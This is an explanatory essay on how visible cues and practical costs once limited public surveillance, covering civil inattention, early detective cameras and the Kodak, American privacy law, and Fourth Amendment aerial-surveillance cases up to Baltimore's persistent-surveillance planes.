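# Social cues that once limited surveillance, and their erosion by inconspicuous AI-enabled sensing

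## How people know they are being watched, and what that knowledge held back

Surveillance in public means watching, recording or tracking people in places anyone may enter, such as streets, parks and shops. For most of history people could usually tell when it was happening, because someone had to come near enough to see or hear them, and hardly anyone had the means to keep it up for long. These two facts limited surveillance well before legislatures and courts took much interest in it. Hand-held cameras, aircraft, phones and, most recently, AI-enabled glasses and recorders have weakened both limits, at different times and to different degrees.

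Social cues once limited surveillance by letting people see when they were being watched. When a stranger in a park points a camera at a woman, for example, she knows who is taking the picture, or at least what he looks like, and she can tell from the way he holds the camera that he is photographing her and not the pond. She can turn her face away, ask him to stop, leave, or appeal to people nearby, who have also seen him and may take her side. In the United States he generally breaks no law by taking the picture, and he doesn't have to answer her. But he has to take it in front of her, and he can't photograph anyone else while he does.

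A *cue* is anything a person can sense that lets her know someone is observing or recording her. In the park, the cues are the man, his camera and the direction of its lens. *Practical limits* are the cost, labor and time that made long or wide surveillance rare, whatever the law allowed. The man has to spend his afternoon watching, and he can stand in only one place. Both the cues and the limits come from his physical presence, so people seldom had reason to tell them apart.

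### The rule against staring

A rule that few people ever put into words helps restrain the man. The sociologist Erving Goffman described it in *Behavior in Public Places* (1963) and called it civil inattention. A stranger looks at another person just long enough to acknowledge that she is there, then looks away to show that he has no special interest in her. On a sidewalk, Goffman wrote, people eye each other until they are about eight feet apart and then lower their eyes, in "a kind of dimming of lights". *On Doing Being a Stranger* (2005) explains that the look must show neither recognition, which would invite contact, nor distrust or hatred. People follow a similar rule when they overhear others. In an example from Time's *Sociology*, a magazine piece on Goffman's ideas, a visitor who cannot help overhearing his host's telephone call gazes out of the window or makes a show of lighting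 a cigarette.

Someone who stares does so in view of the person being stared at, and usually of others. Goffman thought that staring weakens the starer's own claim to civil treatment, so that people may feel free to glare back or say something. A stare can also be a penalty. A person who behaves oddly in public receives what Goffman called an "overlong look", a hint to correct the behavior. Someone who keeps a camera on a stranger for half a minute can expect such looks from people nearby, and many people would find that unpleasant enough not to start filming.

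Sociologists at the University of Helsinki measured how well people keep the rule in *Civil inattention* (2023). An experimenter with a small video camera hidden on her chest walked a set route through the center of a Finnish city in six 90-minute sessions. She wore ordinary clothes, dark glasses with a sun hat that covered her face, or a black robe and face veil. The researchers timed the gazes in 100 passings for each outfit, frame by frame. Glances that fitted Goffman's description lasted a median of 0.06 seconds. The researchers treated looks of up to half a second as still civil and a look of about a second as a stare. People broke the rule about ten times as often when she wore the hat or the veil as when she wore ordinary clothes. So strangers do follow the rule, but they break it more often for people who look out of place to them, and it never protected everyone equally. An earlier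 campus study by Patterson (2005), which the Helsinki researchers cite, found that women drew four times as many gazes as men.

The same experiment shows how little civil inattention can do about a device that nobody notices, because the rule can restrain only observers whom other people can catch watching. The experimenter was told to behave normally, neither seeking nor avoiding eye contact. Passersby who judged her by her eyes had nothing to object to, and the camera recorded them anyway. Finnish law permits filming in public without consent, and the researchers argued that they could not have captured natural behavior if people had known they were being filmed.

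### Privacy as a sense of who is near

In *Science* in 2022, Alessandro Acquisti, Laura Brandimarte and Jeff Hancock proposed that people depend on visible conduct in this way because they judge privacy largely by sensing whether others are present. In an essay on the article, Brandimarte and Acquisti (2022) argue that ancestors who could detect others nearby, and choose between exposure and seclusion, had an advantage over those who could not. People still do this without thinking, as when they notice a stranger walking too close behind them or drop an intimate subject when an acquaintance comes up. Online they hear no footsteps and see no faces, so nothing alerts them. Brandimarte calls this a "privacy mismatch" in the University of Arizona's *Why your privacy behaviors differ online versus real world* (2022). In the University of Sussex's *The Privacy Mismatch* (2021), Azim Shariff, William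 Jettinghoff and a colleague similarly trace these intuitions to the need to protect body, territory and reputation in the company of others.

Places are cues too. *Psychological Underpinnings of Trust and Privacy Perception in the Medical Metaverse* notes that people expect privacy in a bathroom but not in a drugstore. They generally get privacy in a bathroom, because solid walls and a shut door keep observers out.

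Much of the evidence for the account is historical and anthropological. Brandimarte and Acquisti mention the head of an ancient Roman household, who had his slaves move their cots to a remote corner when he wanted an evening alone, and the Mehinacu of South America, who lived communally but built private houses miles away. *Secrets and Likes* (Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, 2020) cites similar cases that the psychologist Irwin Altman collected in the 1970s: Javanese people who spoke softly and hid their emotions, Tuareg who covered almost the whole face, and Pygmies in Zaire who rearranged their huts when newcomers arrived. Altman concluded that the desire for privacy is universal while the means vary by culture. The cases support that conclusion fairly well, but they are much weaker evidence that natural selection produced the habit of seeking privacy, since groups living close together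 could each have worked out soft voices and screens for themselves.

Experiments provide closer, though still incomplete, evidence of the mechanism. According to the abstract of *Are There Evolutionary Roots To Privacy Concerns?*, the evolutionary conjecture cannot be tested directly. The paper's experiments look for indirect evidence by testing whether signs of another person in the room change what people disclose on a screen, and the abstract mentions only preliminary results. Better evidence that people rely on cues, and that cues can mislead them, comes from a study by John and colleagues (2011), which Acquisti and colleagues describe. Students used a website to answer questions about embarrassing or illegal acts. Some saw an official-looking university page with assurances of confidentiality, and others saw an amateurish one. Independent raters judged the official page much safer, yet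 students admitted considerably more on the amateurish page, presumably because the official one reminded them that disclosure carries risks.

People also care about more than whether a listener is present. Klitgaard and Fessler (2026), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Privacy and Information-Management Psychology*, gave 425 and then 120 American participants short stories about someone learning another person's medical information. In one, an office worker discusses a health problem with a spouse by phone, and a colleague at the printer overhears through the closed door. In the larger study, participants judged the situation more harshly when the listener had meant to hear, and more harshly still when the listener passed the news on. A person can look around a room for listeners but has almost no way to sense where the information goes afterwards, and recordings spread further than gossip.

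People can also learn of surveillance without any cue, by reading about it. After Edward Snowden revealed secret American surveillance programs in 2013, readers in the United States became less likely to open Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects, according to research that Acquisti and colleagues cite. Because this knowledge is not tied to a particular moment or observer, people cannot step aside briefly and then carry on. They can only hold back all the time or give up the effort, even if they still mind being watched. Draper and Turow (2019) describe internet users giving up in this way and call it "digital resignation".

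### Costs that worked like rights

In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, the legal scholar Harry Surden (2007) argued that practical limits protect privacy in much the way that legal rights do. He drew on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's view that one person's right consists of other people's duty to refrain from something. Laws can make people refrain, but so can fences and expense. Surden called such expense a "latent structural constraint" because it follows from the state of technology and nobody designed it. He gave the example of secretly sequencing a person's DNA to learn which diseases she might develop, which was so expensive in 2007 that society didn't need a rule against it. Companies now sell whole-genome sequencing for a few hundred dollars.

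Such a barrier can be stronger than a statute while it lasts. A driver can break a speed limit and risk the fine, but he cannot exceed a maximum speed built into the car. High costs similarly prevent most of the conduct instead of punishing some of it later. But the protection disappears when the cost does, often abruptly. Surden compared this to the repeal of a privacy law, except that no legislature decided on it. Officials may not even notice, since nobody had written the protection down. He therefore advised them to ask which costs each new technology lowers, so that they can find the exposed interests before it spreads. He also thought the idea was politically useful, because a statute passed after the barrier falls can count as continuing an old protection, which is easier to defend than inventing a new one.

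The argument is weak where it infers that people had something like a right against a practice because it used to be expensive. Expense blocks good uses along with bad ones, and often nobody ever considered whether the conduct should be possible. Surden conceded both points. He treated whether a given interest deserves protection as a question of policy, and he wanted any replacement rule to be narrower than the cost it replaced. His argument helps identify what a new device has taken away but leaves open how much of it to restore. Expense also did not protect everyone, since police could always assign a team to follow one suspect, though not the whole town.

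The cues that tell people they are being watched and the practical limits on watching them can disappear separately. In the Finnish street experiment, there was almost no cue, because the researchers hid the camera and thought passersby were unlikely to notice it. But someone still had to walk the route for nine hours, and the researchers, who worked through the footage by hand, analyzed 300 of roughly 2,000 passings.

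Court records show the reverse. Surden pointed out that the files of ordinary lawsuits contain Social Security numbers and financial details that anyone could, in principle, read. In practice, a reader had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and search thousands of pages. Courts removed most of that work when they put searchable documents on public websites. The courtroom itself need not have changed. A witness still sees the public benches and the reporter taking down her words, so she has the same cue as before that someone is making a public record of her, but a curious stranger can now find that record with much less effort.

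### The Fourth Amendment and what people expose

In the United States, the main constitutional limit on surveillance is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. A *search*, in this sense, is a government intrusion that the Amendment regulates. It usually requires a warrant from a judge, who must first find probable cause, meaning good grounds to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. If police search without a warrant and no exception applies, a court may refuse to admit what they found. If their conduct is not a search or a seizure, the Amendment does not apply, and they need neither a warrant nor any suspicion.

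For decades, when deciding whether the government had conducted a search, the Supreme Court looked mainly for a physical intrusion on someone's property. That changed with *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles and recorded Charles Katz passing on betting information. They never entered the booth, but the Court held that they had conducted a search and should have obtained a warrant. Although anyone could see Katz through the glass, he had shut the door to keep out what Justice Potter Stewart called "the uninvited ear", and he was entitled to assume that nobody was listening. In a separate opinion, Justice John Marshall Harlan supplied the test that later courts adopted, the *reasonable expectation of privacy*. Under this test, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on privacy that a person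 actually expects and that society accepts as reasonable. But expectations change with technology, so a listening device that became common enough could destroy the expectation that had restrained its use.

Stewart's opinion is also the usual source of the *public exposure rule*. He wrote that the Amendment does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public", so police may observe it without a warrant. The woman in the park has exposed her face, her companions and the time of her visit to anyone who walks by, and an officer may write all of it down. In 1967 the rule did little to reduce her privacy, because she could see most of the people who could see her, and no police force could spare an officer for every bench. Courts have since had to decide whether the rule still fits when people cannot see most of those watching them and police can watch far more places than they have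 officers for. Some judges have turned to the mosaic theory, the view that many observations, each lawful alone, can together amount to a search because of what they reveal in combination.

The Fourth Amendment restricts governments, not private people. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let federal prosecutors keep papers that private individuals had stolen from a man's office, because no official had taken part in the theft. The public exposure rule permits the man with the camera to take his photograph if he is a police officer, but the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply at all if he is a private citizen acting on his own. The woman then has to rely on statutes, private lawsuits and custom.

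## The hand-held camera of 1888 and the first claims to privacy in public

Until about 1880 a photographer could hardly take a stranger's portrait without the stranger's help. The photography blog post *Early Street Photography* describes the usual method, the wet plate. The photographer pitched a tent to serve as a darkroom, coated a sheet of glass with collodion, a sticky solution, made a long exposure and developed the plate at once. Anyone who moved during the exposure came out blurred, so the subject had to know about the picture and hold still. Dry plates made the tent unnecessary and exposures much shorter, and cameras became small enough to hold in the hand.

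Some inventors set out to make these cameras inconspicuous. In 1881 Thomas Bolas patented one that he called the "detective camera", according to a history page by the tour company Jack the Ripper Tour, and the name stuck. Schmid's model, patented in 1883, was the first hand-held camera in commercial production in the United States. *500 Cameras*, a book on historic equipment, explains that "detective camera" meant any camera that a photographer could use without the subject's knowledge, and that most were simply small. A few were disguised as other objects. The Otago Museum describes one that looked like a parcel tied with string and another that fitted into the crown of a bowler hat. C. P. Stirn's camera, patented in 1886, was a flat metal disc that hung under a waistcoat, with the lens poking through a buttonhole like a button. The one in the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, is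 about 15 centimeters across and took six small pictures on a single plate. Exibart Street's *19th Century Street Photography With a Spy Camera* recounts how Carl Størmer, a Norwegian student, walked through Oslo with a camera of this type, greeting and secretly photographing passersby, many of whom are smiling in the pictures.

The Kodak, which George Eastman put on sale in 1888, was a plain, undisguised box that cost $25, or more than $700 in today's money according to PetaPixel's *How the Kodak Brownie Changed Privacy Rights Forever* (2021). Its roll film made photography easy for people who knew nothing about chemistry. They mailed the whole camera to the factory, where staff developed and printed the pictures and put in a new roll. By 1905 the company had sold 1.2 million cameras, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*. The Kodak let people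 take photographs without the subject's cooperation, but it left a cue in place, since anyone who looked in the right direction could still see a person pointing a box at her.

### Alarm in the newspapers and on the beach

Complaints about photography began before the Kodak was introduced. In 1884 the New York Times called photography a national scourge in a story titled "The Camera Epidemic". In 1889, in a passage quoted by the History News Network, it described the amateur who asks a young lady for her picture and, if she refuses, tries to catch her off guard "just out of spite". Ten years earlier her refusal would probably have settled the matter, because he would have needed her to hold still.

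Some resorts tried to ban the cameras. In July 1891 the founder of Asbury Park, a seaside town in New Jersey, forbade Kodaks on the beach and ordered the police to arrest any snapshotter "caught in action". According to the report that the American Journal of Photography printed that September, many young women had given up bathing for fear of ending up in somebody's album. The report is half a joke, and its writer suspected that the founder mainly wanted to appease women he had forced to wear stockings in the water, so it is weak evidence of how many bathers stayed away. The ban also relied on the cue that the Kodak had kept, because the police could arrest only photographers they noticed.

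Some people reacted violently. Smithsonian magazine mentions a New York Times column about Reginald Vanderbilt, an heir to the railroad fortune, horsewhipping a man he accused of photographing him without permission. PetaPixel argues that the rich protested first because the early buyers of $25 cameras included reporters, who had the most to gain from pictures of them. That may explain why the rich complained loudest in print, but the jokes about Asbury Park only make sense if ordinary bathers minded too.

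### Warren and Brandeis on the "instantaneous photograph"

Two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, turned these complaints into a legal argument in *The Right to Privacy*, published in the Harvard Law Review in December 1890. Their main target was the gossip press. They wrote that "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise" had invaded private and domestic life, and asked whether the judge-made common law already contained a remedy.

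Libel and slander law protects a person's reputation, not her feelings, and a good likeness does not damage its subject's reputation even if she hates to see it in print. Warren and Brandeis therefore looked to cases in which courts had stopped people from publishing private letters, diaries and works of art. Judges usually explained these rulings as protecting property, but Warren and Brandeis thought this explanation failed. Suppose a man writes to his son that he did not dine with his wife on a certain day. Nobody may publish the letter or even the fact it records, although that fact is not a literary work and has no market value. An English court had likewise forbidden a publisher even to describe etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the courts were really protecting an "inviolate personality", and that this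 principle covers a person's face as well as her letters.

Other courts had relied on contract or trust, and the new cameras mattered most to these cases. In *Pollard v. Photographic Co.* (1888) an English court stopped a photographer from selling a customer's portrait because he had implicitly promised, when he took her order, to make copies only for her. During the argument the judge asked whether a man who took the picture "on the sly" would be free to exhibit it. Her own lawyer answered that in such a case there would be no contract to enforce. As long as a person had to sit for a portrait, she had dealings with the photographer and could hold him to their terms. Once a stranger with a hand-held camera could photograph her surreptitiously, she had neither the cue that a sitting provided nor an agreement to enforce. Warren and Brandeis therefore argued that the law needed a tort, a wrong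 for which people can sue someone they have never dealt with.

Warren and Brandeis kept their proposed right narrow, applying it only to publication. It would not stop anyone from publishing matters of public or general interest, and it would end once the person consented or published the facts herself. Neither truth nor the absence of malice would be a defense. A successful plaintiff would get damages, including for hurt feelings, and occasionally an injunction. They had in mind the recent case of the actress Marion Manola, whom a photographer had caught in tights with a flash from a theater box. She had asked the court only to stop the use of the picture. Under their theory, a woman photographed in a park might have kept her portrait out of a newspaper, but she couldn't have stopped the photographer from adding it to his album.

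### Abigail Roberson's face on a flour advertisement

New York's highest court rejected the argument for a legal right to privacy by four votes to three in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902). The defendants had printed about 25,000 copies of a portrait of Abigail Roberson, a teenager, under the words "Flour of the Family" without her consent. Friends recognized her on posters in stores and saloons, strangers jeered, and she took to her bed with shock. She asked for $15,000 and an order to stop the use of her portrait.

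Chief Judge Alton Parker found no trace of a right of privacy before the article of 1890, and he saw no limit to it. If a person could sue over a picture, he reasoned, she could also sue over a written description or an insult, and a court could suppress a portrait "obtained upon the street by an impertinent individual with a camera". He thought that only a legislature could draw the necessary arbitrary line, for instance around advertising. Judge John Clinton Gray, in dissent, would have granted Roberson the injunction. But he considered photographing itself "a species of aggression" that was "an irremediable and irrepressible feature of the social evolution", and he objected only to the use of the picture for gain. His reasoning would therefore not have helped people who simply disliked being photographed.

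Newspapers attacked the ruling, and the legislature took up Parker's suggestion. The resulting law, enacted on April 6, 1903, made it a crime to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and it let the person sue. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) confirms that the law is still in force and that New York courts still recognize no wider common-law right. When Parker ran for president in 1904, he told reporters that he wanted to stand comfortably in public without constantly worrying that "some fellow with a camera" would photograph him. Roberson wrote to remind him that he had no such right. The statute her case had inspired would have helped him only if someone used the picture for advertising or trade.

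### Why the tort rarely reaches the street

Courts elsewhere were more willing to recognize a right of privacy. Georgia's supreme court did so soon after New York's act, and Legal History Blog's *Privacy and Public Image* (2015) counts fifteen jurisdictions that recognized the right by 1940. Some of the suits concerned pictures taken on the street, but in the blog's reading the plaintiffs mostly wanted to escape unwelcome publicity, since the pictures exposed nothing private.

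Most states now follow the version in the *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts* (1977), a summary of American common law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. It sorts invasions of privacy into four kinds. Only intrusion could apply to the act of photographing, because it requires no publication. A person commits it by intentionally intruding on someone's "solitude or seclusion", or private affairs, in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Watching an upstairs window through binoculars is one example. A separate tort covers publicity given to private life, but only if the matter is private and reaches the public at large.

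Under the comments in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person walking along a public road is not in seclusion, so anyone may photograph him. He normally cannot complain if a newspaper prints the photograph, because he had left his appearance open to the public eye. A federal judge in Kentucky applied the same reasoning in *Cheatham v. Paisano Publications* (1995), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Invasion of Privacy*. A clothing designer had worn jeans with fishnet panels to a bikers' festival, and a magazine published a photograph of her from behind. The judge dismissed her intrusion claim because she might have expected photographs in front of such a crowd. He let her proceed only with a claim that a company had profited by copying the image onto T-shirts.

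This reasoning resembles the public exposure rule that limits Fourth Amendment protection, and it has the same weakness. It equates a photograph with a long look. A passerby stops seeing a woman when he walks on, but his photograph can show her to people who were never on that street.

### Surveillance that goes too far

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader claimed that General Motors had responded to his criticism of its cars by having people follow him, tap his telephone and question his friends. In *Nader v. General Motors Corp.* (1970), New York's highest court had to decide whether his allegations, if true, described an invasion of privacy under the law of the District of Columbia, where he lived. Chief Judge Stanley Fuld wrote that merely observing Nader in a public place did not invade his privacy, but that "overzealous" surveillance could. One agent had allegedly followed Nader into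 a bank and come close enough to see the denominations of the bills he was withdrawing. Fuld wrote that Nader's presence in a bank gave nobody the right to find out the amount, although he would have had no claim if he had let any casual observer see it.

Judge Charles Breitel went further in his concurrence, arguing that although acts in public may not be confidential individually, "extensive or exhaustive monitoring and cataloguing" of them might still invade privacy. This is the reasoning of the mosaic theory, which judges applied to police decades later. General Motors settled, so no jury decided whether its detectives had invaded privacy.

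Ronald Galella, a freelance photographer, pursued Jacqueline Onassis, the widow of President Kennedy, and her children for years. He jumped into the path of her son's bicycle in Central Park, steered a power boat close to her while she swam and bribed doormen for news of her movements. A trial judge ordered him to stay 50 yards from her and to stop following her. In *Galella v. Onassis* (1973), a federal appeals court cut the distance to 25 feet. Galella could not touch her, block her way or behave in ways likely to alarm her, but he could go on taking and selling her picture. Judge J. Joseph Smith based these limits on New York's law against harassment and left open whether the state's privacy law would also support them.

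The order therefore barred the behavior that made Galella both frightening and easy to notice. Smith remarked that photographers like Galella made themselves as visible and obnoxious as possible. A photographer who stood thirty feet away and startled nobody could have photographed Onassis every day without violating the order.

### Whether people simply got used to cameras

Defenders of new devices often compare them to the Kodak. Boing Boing's *Cameraphone hysteria recapitulates portable camera hysteria of 1888* (2004) made the comparison when phones got cameras, and RealClearBooks' *Privacy and the Good Life* (2024) calls the reaction of the 1880s a "moral panic". On this view, people feared the hand-held camera because it was new, and fear of the next device will pass as that fear did.

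Much of the fear of cameras passed. Beach towns no longer arrest people for carrying them, and camera phones became ordinary within a few years of 2004. People partly got used to cameras, but they also changed the law. The fear, which now looks exaggerated, helped produce a 1903 New York law against using a person's face in an advertisement, such as a flour poster, without written consent. Such use had been one of the worst things a photographer could do with a picture.

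People also came to accept that strangers owned cameras and might catch them in the background of a picture without asking. But the cameras they got used to were ones that someone had to hold and point. Disguised models existed throughout, and their makers advertised sales in the thousands, but that was a tiny share of the market next to Kodak's 1.2 million, so people never had to get used to the possibility that any passerby might have a camera hidden in a buttonhole.

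The number of copies usually stayed small too. A snapshot went into an album or a drawer, and only a newspaper or an advertiser could spread it widely, which is the kind of use Roberson and others fought. Shops sold photographs of strangers, and tobacco companies put them in cigarette packs, but a buyer had no way to find out who an unknown person was. Roberson suffered because people who already knew her saw the poster. Identifying someone from a photograph continued to depend on acquaintance for more than a century.

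The Kodak is reasonable evidence that people will accept a new camera that they can see and whose pictures mostly stay anonymous and close to home, but it is much weaker evidence about a device without those limits. Even a visible camera can meet lasting dislike, as Google Glass did, which was worn on the face. Camera phones have only some of the Kodak's limits. Their users generally still have to raise them, but one upload can send a picture to thousands of people. Lake (2014) describes a petition against a photographer who posted pictures of strangers in Brisbane, some of whom said they felt "violated and sickened". Lake also describes a British journalist who was humiliated to find a picture of herself, eating a salad on the London Underground, in a Facebook group devoted to women eating on trains, and compares these cases with that of a woman who wrote to the Ladies' Home Journal about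 unwanted photographs more than a hundred years earlier.

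## Police aircraft, from California back yards to the whole of Baltimore

A back yard fence protects its owner's privacy partly by making watchers conspicuous. Anyone who wants to see over it has to climb it or use a ladder, and the owner or a neighbor may well notice. Aircraft removed that difficulty, and in the 1980s the Supreme Court had to decide whether police needed a warrant to look into a yard from the air, as they would to climb the fence.

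In September 1982 an anonymous caller told the police in Santa Clara, California, that Dante Ciraolo was growing marijuana behind his house. A six-foot outer fence and a ten-foot inner fence blocked the view from the street. Later that day Officer Shutz and a colleague, both able to recognize marijuana, flew over the house in a private plane at 1,000 feet. They saw plants eight to ten feet tall with the naked eye, in a plot of 15 by 25 feet. A judge issued a warrant based on Shutz's description, and police seized 73 plants.

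In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the flight was not a search. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the yard was *curtilage*, the ground immediately around a house, which the Fourth Amendment protects much as it protects the house itself. But he applied the public exposure rule. The officers had flown in public airspace without touching the property, and anyone looking down from there could have seen the same plants. He added that someone on top of a truck or a two-level bus might have seen over the fences. California's appeals court had stressed that the officers flew out to inspect this one yard, instead of noticing it on a routine patrol. Burger replied that a homeowner's expectation of privacy could hardly differ between two planes at the same height because they were flying for different purposes.

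Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, thought the risk Burger relied on barely existed. Airline passengers get at most a fleeting, anonymous glimpse of the land below and have almost no chance of connecting what they see with a particular person. Powell observed that many people build fences but few build roofs over their back yards, so leaving a yard open to the sky is not a decision to show it to the public. He pointed out that Shutz would have needed a warrant to look in from a ladder. Ciraolo's yard also contained a swimming pool and a patio, which Burger had not mentioned, and the photograph Shutz took from the plane showed the neighbors' yards too.

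Ciraolo could probably have heard the plane, but a small plane over a suburb sounds the same whether or not the people in it are looking for marijuana, so the noise was no cue that anyone was watching him. Burger reasoned that flights are so routine that nobody can expect to escape notice from them. But because flights are routine, people on the ground also have no reason to look up. A policeman peering over the ten-foot fence from the top of a truck would have given Ciraolo a much better cue, since it would have been hard to mistake what he was doing.

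### A mapping camera and a low helicopter

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the reasoning from naked-eye observation to aerial photography in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). Dow had refused the Environmental Protection Agency a second inspection of its 2,000-acre plant in Midland, Michigan. Without seeking a warrant, the agency hired a commercial photographer, who flew over at 12,000, 3,000 and 1,200 feet and took about 75 pictures with a floor-mounted mapping camera that cost more than $22,000. Under magnification, some pictures showed power lines half an inch thick.

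Dow was far better prepared than a homeowner to notice aerial surveillance. Whenever a plane made several passes over the plant, employees tried to get its identification number, traced the pilot with help from the state police and local airports, and asked for the film if he had taken photographs. Dow still learned of the agency's flight only several weeks later, from an independent source.

Burger, again for five justices, held that the agency had not conducted a search. He thought the plant was more comparable to an open field, which the Fourth Amendment does not protect, than to the yard of a house. He wrote that anyone with a plane and an aerial camera could have taken the same pictures, and that the power lines stood out only because of the snow behind them. He conceded that the government might need a warrant to use satellites or other equipment that the public cannot generally get.

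Powell objected that no casual passenger could have seen what the camera recorded, so the public's freedom to fly over the plant did not explain why the agency could photograph it in such detail. He also warned that if protection depends on how unusual the equipment is, privacy will shrink as the equipment becomes common. Burger had moved from what any passenger might see to what any buyer of a $22,000 camera might photograph, which people outside the government were less likely ever to do.

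The U.S. Supreme Court case *Florida v. Riley* (1989) had facts close to *Ciraolo*'s, but the aircraft was a helicopter at 400 feet. Michael Riley lived in a mobile home on five rural acres, behind a wire fence and a "DO NOT ENTER" sign. Trees, shrubs and the home hid the open sides of his greenhouse, but two roof panels were missing. After a tip, a sheriff's officer circled the property twice, looked through the gaps and saw what he thought was marijuana.

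Four justices, in an opinion by Justice Byron White, thought Ciraolo's case settled this one. Federal safety rules let helicopters fly lower than planes, so anyone could legally have flown at 400 feet and seen the same thing. White noted that the country had more than 10,000 registered helicopters and that police in every state used them.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor supplied the fifth vote but rejected White's reliance on safety rules, because regulators write them to prevent crashes, not to protect privacy. She asked whether the public traveled at that altitude "with sufficient regularity" to make Riley's expectation of privacy unreasonable. A homeowner can build a tall fence against a road, she wrote, but he cannot block every view from the air without giving up the use of his yard. She still ruled against Riley because she thought there was reason to believe that the public made considerable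 use of the airspace at 400 feet and above. In her view Riley had to prove otherwise, and he had offered no evidence.

The four dissenters agreed with O'Connor that the answer depended on how often the public flew there, but disagreed with her about the facts and who had to prove them. Justice William Brennan wrote that private helicopters rarely flew over populated areas at 400 feet except near airports or to report on traffic. He argued that police flights should not count, because otherwise the police could destroy an expectation of privacy by flying often. Five justices had therefore adopted a test based on actual public flights, but Riley lost because nobody had counted them. The Los Angeles Times' *Justices Allow Copter Sweeps for Marijuana* reported that state and local authorities already used hovering helicopters widely in California, and that the ruling left open how low they could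 go.

White had qualified his opinion by noting that the officer saw no intimate details of home life and that the helicopter caused no undue noise, wind, dust or threat of injury. Brennan found it puzzling that noise, wind and dust should measure an invasion of privacy. He asked readers to imagine a helicopter that could hover silently just above a patio while police noted what books people were reading and who had come to dinner. He argued that, under White's reasoning, such a machine would raise no constitutional problem as long as it obeyed the flight rules.

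Brennan's example shows how badly White's reservation fits the purpose of a cue. Noise and dust are unpleasant, but they also let a family notice that something is overhead and go indoors. A rule that counts them against the police rewards them for flying aircraft that people don't notice. The court order against Ronald Galella, the photographer who pursued Jacqueline Onassis, had a similar effect.

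### State courts and the walls of the home

State courts can read their own constitutions as more protective than the federal one, and some have declined to follow Ciraolo's case. In *State v. Bryant* (2008), Vermont's supreme court held that police needed a warrant to inspect a remote homestead from a helicopter that came as low as about 100 feet. New Mexico's supreme court found a Fourth Amendment violation in *State v. Davis* (2015) because a police helicopter had hovered long and low enough to disturb the property beneath it. That decision follows White's reservation, so police might not have needed a warrant for a quieter aircraft.

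Alaska's supreme court went further in *State v. McKelvey* (2024). After a tip, state troopers flew near John McKelvey's home outside Fairbanks and photographed his greenhouse through a zoom lens. The state argued that small planes are so common in Alaska that any resident must expect a passenger to look into his yard. The court answered that the chance of a passing glimpse does not make it reasonable for police to aim a powerful lens from the air at the space around a home. It required a warrant under the Alaska constitution. The ruling essentially makes Powell's dissent law in Alaska. It also covers quiet flights, because the court considered what the troopers did, regardless of whether McKelvey could have noticed them.

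The federal limit applies at the walls of the house. In 1991, Agent William Elliott of the Interior Department suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana indoors. Indoor growing usually takes high-intensity lamps, so at 3:20 a.m. on January 16, 1992, Elliott and a colleague pointed a thermal imager, which shows relative amounts of heat, at Kyllo's home in Florence, Oregon. They scanned it from a car on the public street in a few minutes. In *Kyllo v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2001) had to decide whether this was a search.

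The justices ruled five to four that it was a search. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that police conduct a search when they use sense-enhancing technology to learn anything about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in, at least where the technology is "not in general public use". Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that heat leaves a house on its own, and that any passerby might notice snow melting faster on one part of a roof than on another.

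Kyllo had no cue, and Scalia's rule protected him whether or not he should have noticed anything. But its phrase about general public use has the weakness Powell warned of in Dow's case. Anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone for a few hundred dollars, so the police could argue that the protection has lapsed. The rule also concerns the interior of a home, so it doesn't directly help someone walking down a street, where the public exposure rule applies most strongly.

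### Thirty-two square miles in every picture

Baltimore police tested that rule on a whole city. In August 2016 residents learned from news reports that the department had been watching the city for months from planes with high-tech cameras, through an Ohio contractor called Persistent Surveillance Systems. The department ended the flights after a public outcry. Residents could presumably have seen the planes at any time but had not suspected they were being watched, which is good evidence that an aircraft over a city is a poor cue of surveillance.

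The police tried again, this time openly, when Commissioner Michael Harrison announced a six-month pilot in December 2019. The department held one public meeting before the pandemic forced it to move the presentations to Facebook. The philanthropic organization Arnold Ventures paid for the program, for which the initial funding request was about $3.7 million. That was a little over six dollars per resident, not enough to pay officers to follow even a small fraction of them.

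According to the Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), several planes flew separate orbits for at least 40 hours a week. Their cameras took one picture per second, each covering about 32 square miles. In good weather the planes covered around 90 percent of the city for an estimated twelve hours a day. The contract limited them to daylight and to a resolution of one pixel per person or vehicle, although the technology required neither limit. At that resolution, people appeared as blurred dots even when an analyst magnified the picture.

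The police were to use the pictures only to investigate homicides and attempted murders, shootings with injury, armed robberies and carjackings. The contract called for keeping images for 45 days. Auditors from the Policing Project at New York University, brought in by the city, found that the contractor kept everything during the first three months. After that it kept most images for longer than 45 days, because a single useful request led it to store all the images from that day. By the end the archive held 6,683,312 images covering 1,916.6 hours.

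### How a dot became a person

An investigation began with a known time and place. When detectives asked for help with a shooting, for instance, an analyst opened the pictures taken at that moment, found the dots at the scene and followed them second by second, forward and backward in time. The contractor promised a first briefing within 18 hours and a fuller report within 72. A report could include where people at the scene had come from and gone to, whom they had met, and where the people they met had come from and gone to.

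A dot does not identify anyone by itself, but its route usually passes other sources of information. The contract provided for linking the pictures with the city's street cameras, gunshot detectors and license plate readers. If a dot was a car that passed a plate reader, police could use the plate to find the owner. If it was a pedestrian who passed a street camera, they might get a picture of his face. If it stopped at a house in the evening, they could find out who lived there and look for the dot again the next morning.

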